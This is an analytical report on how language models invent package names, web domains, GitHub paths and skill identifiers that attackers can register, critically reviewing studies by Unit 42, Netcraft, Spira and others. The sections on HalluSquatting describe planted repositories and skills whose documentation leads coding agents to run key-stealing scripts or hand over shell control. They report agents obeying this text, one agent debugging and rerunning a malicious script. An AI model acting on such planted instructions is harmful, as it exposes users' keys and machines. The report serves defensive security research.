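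The next table applies it to three hypothetical names. All the inputs are assumed and serve only to show how the factors interact.

| Type of name | Requests per month (assumed) | Probability of the name (assumed) | Share acted on unchecked (assumed) | Expected installs per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common task, nearly certain mistake | 10,000 | 90% | 5% | 450 |
| Rare task, nearly certain mistake | 100 | 95% | 5% | about 5 |
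| Very common task, rare mistake | 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 5% | 100 |

The most persistent of the three names is worth the least to an attacker, because hardly anyone asks the question that produces it. The third name brings in twenty times as many installs as the second, but an attacker who looked only for persistence would miss it, because it would almost certainly not appear in a test of ten repeats. Spira and colleagues therefore chose their targets by both popularity and the probability of a mistake.

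An attacker can also register many names to capture more of the false recommendations. Yuan and colleagues calculated that the 50 most frequent false skill names covered 96% of Claude Sonnet's false recommendations in their repetition test, and that 500 names covered 57% across all seven models and agents. A real attacker would cover less, because the researchers ranked the names and measured the coverage on the same answers. New questions from strangers would produce names not on the list.

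Researchers can estimate the second factor by asking models questions, as all the studies above did. Model makers have the best data on the first factor, but outsiders can get a rough idea from forum votes, download counts and lists of trending projects. The total is large. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *Package Hallucinations*, point out that with tens of millions of code completions a day, even a rate below one percent would produce tens of thousands of invented packages daily.

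Nobody has measured the third factor well. Spracklen and colleagues assume in their main study that users trust the model completely, which sets the share at 100%. Yuan and colleagues registered a false skill name, got Claude Code to recommend it, and then told the agent to install it, which it did. This shows that the attack can work, but not how often real users would give that instruction. Download counts for a planted package don't isolate the third factor either, because they reflect all three factors as well as automated scanners that fetch every new upload.

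If the share in the first row of the table were 1%, the name would get 90 installs a month, and at 50% it would get 4,500. A better estimate would have to combine the registries' logs of failed requests with model makers' counts of how often their models suggested each name.

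## Do models also invent web addresses that criminals register?

Language models invent web domains, and criminals have later registered some of them. Unit 42, which published the main study in June 2026, concludes that attackers already register these domains to intercept traffic from AI systems. But its evidence also fits a simpler explanation, that phishers and language models both make up names by adding an ordinary word to a brand name.

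### Which parts of an address a stranger can claim

Suppose a bank's website is northbank.example. (Nobody can register names ending in .example, which is reserved for illustrations.) A model that gives a wrong address for the bank's billing page could have invented any of three parts of the address.

| Invented part | Example | Who could create it |
|---|---|---|
| Path | northbank.example/billing/login | The bank |
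| Subdomain | billing.northbank.example | The bank |
| Domain | northbank-billing.example | Anyone who buys it |

The path is the part of a web address after the domain, and the bank's own web server decides what appears there. The subdomain is the part in front of the domain. *ClaimMirage* (2026), a study of how language models judge suspicious domain names, explains that whoever registers a domain can normally create the subdomains under it. An outsider therefore can't put a page at an invented path or subdomain without breaking into the bank's systems, and a customer who follows such a link usually gets an error. An invented domain contains the bank's name, but the bank doesn't control it unless it buys the domain before someone else does.

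Sites that let the public create pages are an exception, because anyone can claim a path there. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* describes a fake Wells Fargo login page on Google Sites, a free service for building web pages. The AI search engine Perplexity put that page at the top of its answer to a question about where to log in. But Perplexity had found an existing page rather than invented an address.

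### Netcraft's test of login addresses

In July 2025, Netcraft, a company that detects phishing sites and gets them taken down, published a test of models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. Its researchers asked the models where to log in to 50 brands in industries such as finance, retail and utilities, using plain questions like those of a customer who has lost a bookmark. Over several rounds, the models gave 131 different host names (a domain together with any subdomain) across 97 domains. Of these domains, 64 belonged to the right brand, 28 were unregistered, parked or inactive, and 5 belonged to unrelated businesses.

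Of the 97 domains, 33 (34%) did not belong to the brand. The researchers counted each domain once, however often the models gave it, so this figure doesn't support Netcraft's conclusion that a chatbot could send more than one in three users to a site the brand doesn't own. If a model gives the right domain nine times and a wrong one once, half of its distinct domains are wrong but only a tenth of its answers are. Netcraft's summary also applies the 34% to the 131 host names instead of the 97 domains, and Security Boulevard's *Report Finds LLMs Are Prone to Be Exploited by Phishing Campaigns* (2025) repeated that mistake.

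An attacker could not have bought all of the 28 inactive domains either, because some were parked and already had owners. Netcraft doesn't say how many. The models did worse on credit unions and regional banks than on global brands, and Netcraft's explanation is that small institutions rarely appear in training data.

### What Unit 42 did

Unit 42 ran a much larger test and tried to provoke mistakes. For each of 913 brands, an automated agent researched the company's real products and portals, then wrote questions that exploited known weaknesses of language models, such as their tendency to accept a false premise. After removing questions that were too similar, the researchers had 685,339 prompts. They tested these on two small, inexpensive models, which the report does not name. The models came from different companies and were released in April and June 2025. The researchers ran each prompt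 at three temperatures, from 0.1 (almost no randomness) to 1.5.

The models produced 2.1 million different addresses, of which 809,455, or 37%, did not work. The first model had the higher rate, 44.6% against 27.5%. Lowering the temperature did not eliminate dead addresses, which made up 34.6% of the total at 0.1, 32.5% at 0.7 and 43.1% at 1.5. This matters because an outsider can best predict the mistakes at the lowest temperature.

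These percentages don't measure how often ordinary users receive a dead link. The researchers asked questions meant to cause errors, discarded answers without an address, and counted each distinct address once, as Netcraft had done with domains.

Security databases flagged 13,229 of the addresses, or 0.61%, as malicious. About two thirds of these involved malware and 16% were phishing pages. The addresses were already in use, and a model could have learned some of them from its training text, although Unit 42 describes them as hallucinated. The results show that models sometimes direct people to dangerous sites, but they are not evidence that anyone registered a domain because a model had invented it.

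### 250,000 domains or 87,600?

Unit 42 counted about 250,000 invented domains that were still open to registration, but that figure conflicts with its own breakdown of the 809,455 dead addresses. In the breakdown, 49.7% had an invented path on a registered domain, 39.5% had an invented subdomain under an existing domain, and only 10.8%, about 87,600, had an unregistered domain.

An address contains only one registrable domain, so 87,600 addresses can yield at most 87,600 domains, and the true number would be lower because several addresses often share a domain. For there to be 250,000 unregistered domains, at least 31% of the dead addresses would need to contain one, almost three times the share that Unit 42 gives. The report says that the researchers extracted the parent domain from every dead address and kept the unregistered ones, but it doesn't explain how 87,600 addresses produced 250,000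 domains.

The breakdown also conflicts with the test Unit 42 describes. Unit 42 says it looked up each address in the Domain Name System, the internet's directory of names. Such a lookup uses only the host name, so an invented path on a working website should pass. Yet addresses of this kind make up half of the dead ones.

On the report's definitions, the data support a figure of at most 87,600. Both problems would disappear if the researchers had instead sorted the addresses by their form, since an address with a long path might then count as an invented path even when its domain was also unregistered. This is a guess, and it contradicts the report's definitions, but it has some support from a published case in which the models put an invented subdomain in front of a nonexistent domain.

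That would be about 4% of all the addresses in the study, which is closer to what independent research found. Li and Gao (2025), in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, gave more than 400,000 coding prompts to four models, two from OpenAI and two based on Meta's Llama 3.1. They collected the domains in the answers, tried to reach them, and checked with the domain seller GoDaddy whether the unreachable ones were available. Depending on the model, 1.67 to 3.35% of the domains could be taken over.

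Some of those domains had once been real. In one case, GPT-4o-mini referred to the former website of a JavaScript library whose package still had 433 downloads a week. The domain had expired and was for sale. An attacker can exploit an expired domain in the same way as an invented one, and may also get visitors from old links.

Li and Gao found that the bad domains suggested by different models overlapped by only 0.70% on average. Unit 42 treats agreement between models as a sign that a domain is valuable to attackers, but gives no overall figure for agreement. As with packages, a few shared names could still account for many of the wrong answers that users see.

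All the models in these three studies date from June 2025 or earlier. Assistants that search the web before answering would probably do better, as Spira and colleagues found for repositories.

### Six domains that models and criminals both produced

Unit 42 monitored the unregistered domains for new registrations. Its report describes six domains that criminals used, with part of each name hidden. In the table, the lead time runs from the day a model produced the domain to the day someone registered it.

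| Imitated brand | Visible part of the domain | Lead time | What Unit 42 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A postal service's online marketplace | None | 23 days | Theft of payment and identity details |
| A national postal service | "post-app" | 51 days | A malicious Android app |
| A sports betting company | "login" | 45 days | A fake site that collected passwords |
| A competing betting company | "es" | 40 days | The same fake site under another brand |
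| A European retail bank | "empresas" ("companies") | 35 days | A new registration of a lapsed domain |
| A large bank in the United Arab Emirates | "business" | Minus 11 months | Theft of company logins |

The first case began on March 8, 2026, when the two models produced 13 addresses on a single domain that resembled the marketplace's real one. They did so at all three temperatures. On March 31, someone registered the domain and installed a phishing kit called Montana Empire. The kit copied the real shop's pages, collected card numbers and identity documents, and let its operator obtain victims' one-time passwords through the messaging service Telegram.

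The criminal had built the kit with an AI coding assistant and left the assistant's project folder in the kit's archive. Session logs showed the assistant copying shop pages, writing server code and building the Telegram controls. Unit 42 infers that the criminal also used a model's predictions to choose the domain name. However, Unit 42 doesn't report name selection among the tasks in the logs, and the criminal could have thought of the name without AI.

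In the second case, the models produced the domain on February 18, and someone registered it on April 10. The new site closely copied the postal service's design and offered an app with a false 4.8-star rating and a claim of more than two million users. One person or group registered the two betting domains within 18 minutes of each other and aimed both at customers in Bangladesh.

The report's summary gives lead times of 18 to 51 days, but the shortest among the cases it describes is 23 days. Its list of malicious domains also includes one with the words "benefits portal" that appears in none of those cases. That domain may be the 18-day case.

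The Emirati bank's domain is the most informative of the six. A criminal registered it on April 1, 2025, and used it for nearly a year. Unit 42's two models produced the same domain 11 months after it was registered. Neither model was available before April 2025, so the criminal almost certainly did not get the name from them. The criminal could have got it from an older model or guessed it. Unit 42 presents the match as proof that models invent predictable domains, and that may be right. The match also suggests that criminals can arrive at the same names without using those two models.

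Unit 42 argues that its models can't have learned the malicious domains from training data, because both models came out before criminals registered the domains. By Unit 42's own dates, this is wrong for the Emirati bank's domain. The argument is also weak for the European bank's domain, which had an earlier owner and could have appeared in old web pages.

Criminals also buy lapsed domains because these keep the links, visitors and trust they gained under a previous owner, according to SC Media's *Cybercriminals invest millions in expired domains for illicit activities* (2026). People re-register about 65,000 lapsed domains a day, almost one in five new registrations. One criminal group spent more than $7 million on over 10,000 of them.

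### Could the matches be coincidence?

Phishers combined brand names with ordinary words long before they could use chatbots to suggest addresses. Security researchers call this combosquatting. *Training Large Language Models for Advanced Typosquatting Detection* (2025) gives "support" and "login" as typical additions, and "login" is also the visible word in one of Unit 42's six cases. "App" and "business" are equally obvious choices. A model trained on millions of real and fake web addresses would tend to choose the same words.

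Phishers also register domains in large numbers. In a separate investigation of a text-message scam, Unit 42 counted 136,933 domains registered since January 2024, with thousands of new ones on some days. Many imitated postal services and banks, the kinds of business involved in four of the six cases. The security company Infoblox saw criminals register between 40 and 160 domains a day just to imitate the US Postal Service. Many of these names contain random letters that a model would be unlikely to produce, but others are plausible imitations.

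If criminals register 1,000 plausible brand-plus-word domains a day for the 913 brands, and one in 10,000 of those is on the watch list, chance alone would produce about five matches in 50 days. Both inputs are assumptions and could be much too high or too low. But with tens or hundreds of thousands of names on the list, a handful of matches is weak evidence that criminals are consulting models.

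A control list would provide a better test. For every invented domain, researchers could choose an equally plausible one for the same brand that no model had produced, and watch both. If criminals registered the invented domains much more often, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation. Unit 42 reports no such comparison. It also doesn't say how many of the watched domains were registered in total, so readers can't tell what share of the registrations the six cases make up.

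The report also gives no count of victims and no logs of how they reached the fake sites. They may have followed a chatbot's advice, but criminals who imitate postal services often send links by text message, as in the campaign that Unit 42 investigated separately.

Mistyped links on real websites can point to unregistered domains, which are another kind of phantom domain. IBM's *Spooky action* describes how researchers bought 51 of these domains and compared their traffic with that of a control domain. Of the 51, 88% had more visits than the control, some up to ten times as many. The same method could show whether AI answers bring people to invented domains. Researchers would register a sample of them, put nothing harmful there, and compare the visits with those to similar domains that models do not suggest.

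Some retellings treat the matter as settled. An AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, the OECD's *AI-Hallucinated Domains Enable New Cyberattacks via Phantom Squatting*, classifies Unit 42's findings as an incident in which AI has already caused harm. It reasons that criminals have built and used phishing kits. They have, but Unit 42 did not establish that a model's invention led anyone to those kits. (The OECD notes that the monitor's entries don't represent its official views.)

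Even if every match is a coincidence, the watch list may still be useful, because a defender who knows which domains phishers are likely to choose can act on the day one is registered.

### Why filters miss new domains

Security products often assess an address by its history, and a new domain has none. Block lists contain addresses that someone has already reported, threat feeds add domains that analysts have seen in an attack, and reputation scores depend on observations collected over time.

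Attackers can do a lot before any of these catch up. Unit 42 saw malicious content appear within hours of registration, and the criminal behind Montana Empire had the kit ready on a server before registering the domain. Attackers can also delay discovery by showing harmless pages to automated scanners or making visitors solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out software.

Ordinary phishers rely on new domains for the same reason. In the text-message campaign, 71.3% of the domains were active for less than a week, which Unit 42 attributes to the criminals' efforts to avoid detection.

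However, a filter can count a domain's newness against it. SC Media reports that security systems rate lapsed domains more favourably than new ones. This weakens Unit 42's statement that conventional defences have no signal to act on.

Phantom squatting would have one advantage over ordinary phishing. The attacker sends no message, so email filters have nothing to inspect and no suspicious recipient forwards the link to a security team. But the attacker has to wait for visitors, which gives scanners more time to find the site. A patient attacker could use that time to give the site a harmless history before making it malicious.

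Unit 42 calls proactive discovery "the only defensive posture that addresses phantom squatting at its root". Its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells that defence. Singh's *How AI Hallucinations Create New Security Risks for Users* promotes the company's URL filter, which it says predicts invented domains, watches for their registration and blocks them. Netcraft also sells the monitoring and takedown service it recommends. These commercial interests make independent replication more valuable, but they don't make either company's data wrong. Outsiders would struggle to repeat Unit 42's study, because it names neither model and redacts the malicious domains, though Unit 42 offers the full list on request.

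## What happens when an AI agent fetches the wrong resource itself?

An agent that fetches a planted resource may read it and follow the attacker's instructions before anyone has checked the name. Spira and colleagues ran the main test of this attack, HalluSquatting. The attack succeeded in 20 to 65% of trials using a planted repository against six coding assistants, and in 40 to 100% of trials using planted skills against three personal assistants.

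### From a suggestion to an action

Suppose a user tells a coding assistant to download a popular new project called example-notes and set it up. The project's real path on GitHub is jane-doe/example-notes, but the user doesn't remember the owner, and the model fills in example-notes/example-notes. An attacker has already opened the example-notes account and put a copy of the project there. The agent downloads the copy, reads the introductory file to learn how to install it, and finds a line recommending a "setup check". It runs the check, which sends the user's stored keys to the attacker. The user doesn't notice the theft because the project works.

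Planted instructions can also work without code, for example by getting an agent to send the conversation to an outside server or to tell the user to open a link. Unit 42 points out that a malicious skill can exploit the agent's access to files, the command line and stored passwords, so it doesn't need a software flaw.

HalluSquatting could also reach far more people than earlier prompt injections. Many of those arrived in emails, calendar invitations or shared documents, which the attacker had to send to each target. An attacker can also put instructions on an obscure web page, but few agents will read it, and popular pages are hard to tamper with. An attacker who registers a wrong name that AI models suggest for a popular project gets some of that project's traffic without breaking into anything.

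Many agents ask for permission before they run a command, but people rarely refuse. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. In a study for the company, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers rejected a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. A download from the wrong GitHub account looks much less alarming than those commands, so people would probably catch it even less often.

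### Why models get the owner wrong

Spira and colleagues first questioned six models directly, without tools, to separate the models' mistakes from those of the assistants built on them. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered the same request 100 times for each of 15 projects. This test produced the error rates given earlier, 92.4% for the ten recent projects and 0.9% for the five old ones. In 53 of the 60 combinations of model and recent project, the model never gave the right path.

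The researchers blame the training cutoff, the date at which a model's training data ends. But the old projects were also much more famous than the recent ones, so comparing the two groups can't separate the effect of age from the effect of fame. Each old project had more than 180,000 stars (GitHub users star projects to bookmark them), while most of the recent ones had between 8,000 and 51,000.

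Differences among the recent projects are better evidence for the cutoff. Claude Opus 4.5 always named the right owner for the two oldest, from January and February 2025. GPT-5.2 got the January project right 98 times in 100. The older Gemini 2.5 models never got either right.

One project from the second half of 2025 fits the explanation less well, because Opus 4.5 still named its owner in 77 out of 100 answers. The project's name resembles those of the organisation's earlier work, so the model may have inferred the owner from it.

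Newer models have since replaced all six. They will probably make fewer mistakes with these ten projects but still make the same kind of mistake with projects that appeared after their own training cutoffs.

When a model lacks the name of the owner's account, it often uses the project's name instead, as in the example above. This is a reasonable guess, since many real projects have an account named after them. All six models did this, in 40 of the 60 pairings. Such guesses accounted for 46 to 47% of the paths from OpenAI's models, 15 to 38% from Google's and 10 to 16% from Anthropic's. An attacker could predict these paths without querying any model.

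Only 27% of the 6,000 answers about recent projects gave a path that an attacker could register, because many wrong answers named existing accounts. The share ranged from 2.8% to 58% across projects.

To find the best path for reaching users of all six models, the researchers calculated the share of each model's answers that contained a given path, then averaged the six shares. A path that appeared in 90% of one model's answers and in none of the others' would score 15%. For five of the ten projects, the top-scoring path was available to register and scored between 23% and 35%. For the other five, the highest-ranked available path came between seventh and tenth.

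The paper says that registering the top path would capture 9 to 35% of the wrong answers about a project. That overstates what an attacker could do, because the top path was not available to register for half of the projects, including three where it was the correct path.

All the requests in the study gave only the project's name. If a user pastes the project's full address, the model doesn't have to guess it, but the study did not measure how often people do that.

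### When assistants search the web first

Spira and colleagues then made similar requests to working assistants, which can search the web before downloading anything. Cursor CLI gave the right path in 93.4% of cases when it searched, but the wrong one in 99.1% of cases when it didn't.

These figures come from one assistant running three models on five recent projects. A model would do well without searching on an old, famous project. Many of the 62 errors after a search seem to involve one project that shares its name with others. When the researchers told Gemini 3 Flash to download that project, it chose the wrong path in 55% of trials, compared with at most 6% for each of the other four projects.

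Whether an assistant searches depends partly on the wording of the request. The next table gives results for two models in Cursor CLI, with each pair of figures based on about 100 trials. GPT-5.2 behaved much like Gemini.

| Type of request | Gemini 3 Flash searched | Gemini 3 Flash was wrong | Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched | Claude Sonnet 4.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An order to download the project | 99% | 12% | 21% | 79% |
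| A remark that the user needs to download it | 95% | 13% | 53% | 49% |
| A request to print the download command | 2% | 98% | 49% | 50% |

Gemini may have treated the request to print a command as a writing task that needed no tools. Sonnet, by contrast, searched more often for that request than for a direct order. Asking which command to use worked best. When asked this about the project the researchers studied most closely, all three models searched every time and were almost always right. But no wording was safe for every project, because a search could not always identify which of several projects with the same name the user meant.

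How often an agent gets a path wrong depends on the assistant as much as the model. Google's Gemini CLI, running Gemini 2.5 Flash, searched in about 15% of 500 trials with recent projects. It produced a path that an attacker could register in 26% of the trials, another wrong path in 21%, the right path in 11%, and no usable path in the rest. In Cursor CLI, four models from Google and OpenAI searched in 59 to 99% of trials and gave wrong paths in 1.5 to 8%. Claude Opus 4.5 made no mistakes in 155 usable trials in Cursor CLI, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was wrong 71.5% of the time.

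An update to the assistant can change these results. With the January 2026 version of Cursor CLI, Gemini 3 Flash rarely searched, and in 65 to 75% of trials it gave a path that an attacker could register. With the April version, when told to download the project, it searched in 95% of trials and was wrong in 5.6%. When asked to print the command, it still gave the wrong path 90% of the time. The researchers recommend that assistants always search before they fetch.

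### Why skill names go wrong

Spira and colleagues tested skill installation with OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that gets its skills from the ClawHub marketplace. They asked OpenClaw, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, to install 14 skills by their display names, ten times each. It chose the right identifier in only 13 of the 140 trials. In the other 127, it chose an identifier that belonged to no genuine skill and that an attacker could have registered.

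For half of the skills, the assistant tended to drop a word from the name, usually "skill". For instance, it would turn a request for skill-example-tidy into one for example-tidy. This happened in 60 of 70 trials.

The researchers traced the habit to ClawHub's installation guide, which repeats the word "skill" throughout and is read by the assistant with every install request. They gave the guide to six chat models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and asked what command an assistant should run to install a particular skill. The models dropped the word in 48 of 60 answers. When the researchers replaced "skill" with other words throughout the guide, the number fell to 17. Ten of those 17 answers came from Claude Opus 4.6, which dropped the word every time with both versions, so the guide can't be the only cause.

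These mistakes have little to do with the training cutoff, because the user had already given the assistant the full name. Without the guide, most of the models suggested packages or web addresses that were also wrong.

The other seven skills had display names that differed from their identifiers. The assistant got the identifier wrong in 67 of 70 trials, typically by joining the words of the display name with hyphens, which produced an identifier that no genuine skill used. Three of these skills had documentation in Chinese and did not appear among ClawHub's top ten results for an English request, so searching the marketplace would not have helped the assistant find them.

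The researchers chose the 14 skills because their names had these features, so the error rate of 127 out of 140 does not apply to ClawHub as a whole. They had also registered harmless copies of the skills under the wrong identifiers. If those copies were online during the trials, an assistant that searched the marketplace could easily have found them, which would have increased the count.

The mistakes affect popular skills, though, and they recur across models. ClawHub's second most downloaded skill had 212,000 installs. Four models from Anthropic and OpenAI chose the same wrong identifier for it in 38 of 40 trials and never chose the right one. In a further test, OpenClaw and two related assistants, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, made mistakes in 85 of 90 trials across three skills.

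Yuan and colleagues studied a broader set of requests, in which the user describes a need and the model has to name a skill. They took 5,000 questions from developer forums, wrote another 10,000 from the descriptions of popular skills, and put them all to four standalone models and eight agents. Depending on the system, between 6.5 and 62.0% of the distinct skill names matched nothing in the marketplaces or on GitHub. The average was 43.1% for the forum questions and 29.4% for the questions based on descriptions. Many of the forum questions had no matching skill, so the right answer was to say that none existed.

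Those rates may be much too high, because the counts behind them conflict with other figures in the paper. The counts for the 12 systems add up to 18,338 false names. But the paper reports only 5,669 distinct false names, and all but 410 of these were each produced by only one system. Even if all 12 systems had produced every one of those 410, the total would be only 10,179. The smaller figures may come from a stricter check, but the paper does not explain the difference.

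Some systems also rarely named a skill at all. Claude Code named none for 90.9% of the requests. It produced only 81 distinct false names across 15,000 requests, though these were about a third of the distinct names it gave.

Searching the web helped less with skills than with repositories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a search tool and instructions to use it, yet 49.4% of its distinct skill names were false. A search for a phrase like "invoice reader" returns many pages about reading invoices, which can make the name look real even if no skill has it. A search for a GitHub project is more likely to find the exact path.

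Once an attacker has registered the false name, a search can even lead the agent to the planted skill. In Yuan and colleagues' installation test, Claude Code found their harmless placeholder by searching GitHub.

Anthropic published the standard format for skills in December 2025, after the training cutoffs of every model in the test except Claude Opus 4.7. That model had no search tool, and 36.7% of its distinct skill names were false. Newer training data may help, but a model can know what skills are without knowing the exact identifiers of more than a million of them.

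### The full attack on nine assistants

To test the whole attack on coding assistants, Spira and colleagues chose one project with about 25,000 stars. They registered the wrong path that models gave most often and put a harmless copy of the project there. According to the paper's ethics section, they added the malicious parts only to downloaded copies on their own machines.

The researchers tried two kinds of attack. In one, the project's documentation led the agent to run a script that looked like a routine setup check but sent stored keys (fake ones, in the test) to the researchers' server. The other used written instructions to direct the agent to use its own tools against the user, for example by sending out a summary of the conversation.

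| Assistant | Model | Type of attack | Fetched the planted repository | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Script | 7 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Cursor | GPT-5.2 Codex | Instructions | 7 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Cursor CLI | Grok Code | Script | 17 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 | Script | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 | Instructions | 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
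| Windsurf | SWE-1.5 | Script | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Copilot Chat | GPT-4.1 | Script | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Cline | KAT-Coder-Pro V1 | Script | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

Gemini CLI and Cline sometimes read the project's introductory file on their own after the download, so a single request from the user was enough to trigger the attack. Cursor, Windsurf and Copilot Chat needed a harmless follow-up, such as a question about how to run the project. Some of the planted text contained explicit commands for AI agents, and some looked like ordinary documentation. Both kinds worked, and no coding assistant refused because of the text's content. In one trial, an agent fixed an error in the malicious script and reran it until it worked.

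The table doesn't reliably show which assistant is safest. Five successes in 20 trials is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 47%. The assistants also ran different models, and the researchers tested only one project, which they chose because models so consistently got its owner wrong.

For the personal assistants, the researchers measured the two steps of the attack separately, with ten trials each, and multiplied the results. They first counted how often the assistant fetched the planted skill. Then they installed two malicious versions of the skill on their own machine and asked the assistant to use them. One copied the user's messages to an outside server, and the other gave the attacker remote control of the command line.

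With Claude Sonnet 4.6, both versions of the attack worked every time in OpenClaw, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw. With Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, they worked in eight of ten trials, because the model did not fetch the planted skill in the other two. Also in OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 Codex always fetched the skill and leaked the messages, but it gave up control of the command line in only four of ten trials. It was the only model that fully inspected the skill's code before running it, and it sometimes refused to continue.

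An attacker who controlled many machines this way could combine them into a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that can attack websites or mine cryptocurrency. The paper's title refers to this threat, but the researchers took over only their own machines.

The study used harmless public copies, so it did not test whether GitHub or ClawHub would have caught malicious ones. ClawHub told the researchers that registering a name is not enough for an attack, because it scans skills and blocks malicious releases. Spira and colleagues reply that other researchers have bypassed such scanners with simple techniques and that one investigation found 824 malicious skills on ClawHub.

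Newer models may also be better at ignoring planted instructions. In a July 2026 test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with the automatic check on. With a similar check, 5.8% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But the test did not involve wrongly recalled repositories or skills, and a script that ordinary-looking documentation recommends may be harder to recognise as an attack than an instruction that contradicts the user's request.

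### How the companies responded

Spira and colleagues reported their findings to the companies between February and May 2026. Most replied that the problem was outside their responsibility or their bug-bounty programs, which pay outsiders for finding security flaws. GitHub said that people are supposed to be able to create repositories under unclaimed names, and attributed the risk to the models and assistants. Cursor's program excludes cases in which a user asks the AI to download an untrusted repository. Anthropic replied that the affected assistants were other companies' products and that its program does not cover hallucinations.

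OpenClaw said that users who install a skill have chosen to trust it. NanoClaw said its agents run in isolated containers, so an attacker could take whatever the agent could access but could not reach the rest of the machine.

A few companies were more receptive. Google passed the report to a product team, and Cline said it would consider adding warnings. ClawHub agreed that wrong identifiers are a supply-chain risk for agents. It said it was considering whether to reserve the riskiest names and make assistants confirm a skill's details before installing it.

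## Have attackers used invented package names in practice?

Attackers have probably registered package names that models invent, but there is little public evidence of it. Researchers know of only one invented name that was later used for malware, and nobody has identified a victim who followed a model's suggestion to such a package.

Proving an attack requires showing that a model produced the package name before anyone registered it, that the package was malicious, and that someone installed it because of a model. The table shows how the main cases measure against these three conditions, starting with the strongest evidence of an attack.

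| Case | Did a model produce the name first? | Was the package malicious? | Did anyone install it because of a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One npm name in Churilov's study | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| react-codeshift | Almost certainly | No, a researcher registered it | Probably, a few times a day |
| huggingface-cli | Yes | No, a researcher registered it | Probably, but nobody knows how often |
| unused-imports | Not shown | Yes, though its apparent author denies bad intent | Not shown |
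| August 2026 npm campaign | Not shown | Yes | Not shown |

### One malicious package among 25 registrations

The five models in Churilov's test invented 2,282 distinct package names in April 2026. When Churilov checked the registries in November, other people had registered 25 of them, 22 on PyPI and 3 on npm.

One of the three npm packages had contained malware, and npm had replaced it with an empty placeholder under the same name. The public record of the malware dates from after the models' answers, so the model suggested the name first. But Churilov does not report whether anyone installed the package, and the attacker may have found the name without a model. Many invented names differ by one character from a real package's name, so a criminal looking for good misspellings would choose some of the same ones.

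Two of the other 24 packages were empty, and the publisher of one described it as a name reservation. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the remaining 22. Some could be malicious, some could belong to researchers keeping the names from attackers, and others may be ordinary projects whose developers chose a name that a model also suggested.

That last possibility makes the figure of 25 hard to interpret. PyPI grew from about 600,000 packages in January 2025 to 857,000 in July 2026, and some new projects could have taken invented names by chance. Churilov's study, like Unit 42's study of domains, has no control list of names that no model had produced, so the 1% of invented names that people registered in six months may be no more than the normal rate for equally plausible names.

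The study was designed to test whether publishing invented names helps attackers. On April 30, 2026, Churilov accidentally put the list of names that all five models had invented online, where it stayed until November. During that time, people registered 1 of the 104 published names (1.0%) and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones (1.1%). His main comparison was between the published names and the unpublished names that exactly four models had invented, because these most resemble the published ones. Among names matched for length and frequency, people had registered none of the 87 published names and 2 of the 101 unpublished ones.

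This is some comfort to researchers who worry about disclosure, but the test was weak. With groups this small, it could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10.5%. The list may also have reached few attackers. Churilov counted 20 downloads of the archive that contained it and one public copy of the repository.

He also found at least 23 names in the models' answers that had hosted malware before the test, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI. These cases differ because attackers used the names first, perhaps as misspellings of popular packages, and the models suggested them after the registries had removed the malware. Churilov calls such names natural targets for slopsquatting. The 13 on npm are safe for now because npm holds them with placeholders.

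### A name that spread by copying

The clearest example of a package name invented by a model reaching other people's machines involved no attacker. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, had been searching GitHub for commands that refer to packages nobody had published. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, he describes registering the npm name react-codeshift on January 14, 2026.

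The name react-codeshift blends two real tools for rewriting code automatically, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Eriksen traced it to a single update that added 47 agent skills to a public GitHub repository on October 17, 2025. He says a language model wrote the skills, with no apparent human review. At least two of them contained instructions for agents to run react-codeshift with npx, a program that comes with npm and downloads a package if the machine does not already have it. The commands also included made-up file paths in the style of the real tools.

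Other people then copied the skills. About 100 copies kept the file in its original place, one user added it to more than 30 repositories, and someone translated it into Japanese. The package name appeared in 237 repositories by the time Eriksen registered it, none of them well known.

The 237 repositories only contained the command, and they contained it before Eriksen registered the name, when there was nothing to download. Retellings often get this wrong. DZone reports that the name spread to 237 repositories after Eriksen registered it, and 張 writes that 237 repositories downloaded the package within weeks.

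Eriksen published an empty package and tracked its downloads. It had about 74 on the first day and 12 over the next five days. In his experience, automated scanners and mirrors download a new package 60 to 100 times on the first day, and a package nobody wants gets no downloads after that. He concludes that the later downloads came from agents following the skills. This is probably right, as the name has no other known source, but a person who read the file and ran the command would add to the count in the same way.

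The case also shows that an attacker does not need every victim's model to make the same mistake. One model invented the name once, and people and agents then got it from a file. A name spread this way stays useful to an attacker even if newer models stop inventing it.

### 30,000 downloads of an empty package

The most famous test of the attack produced far more downloads, but they are harder to attribute. In his 2024 follow-up, Lanyado uploaded an empty package to PyPI as huggingface-cli, the wrong name that models kept giving for Hugging Face's command-line tool. He also uploaded a dummy package with a meaningless name, to see how many downloads came from scanners. In three months, huggingface-cli got more than 30,000 downloads that he considered authentic.

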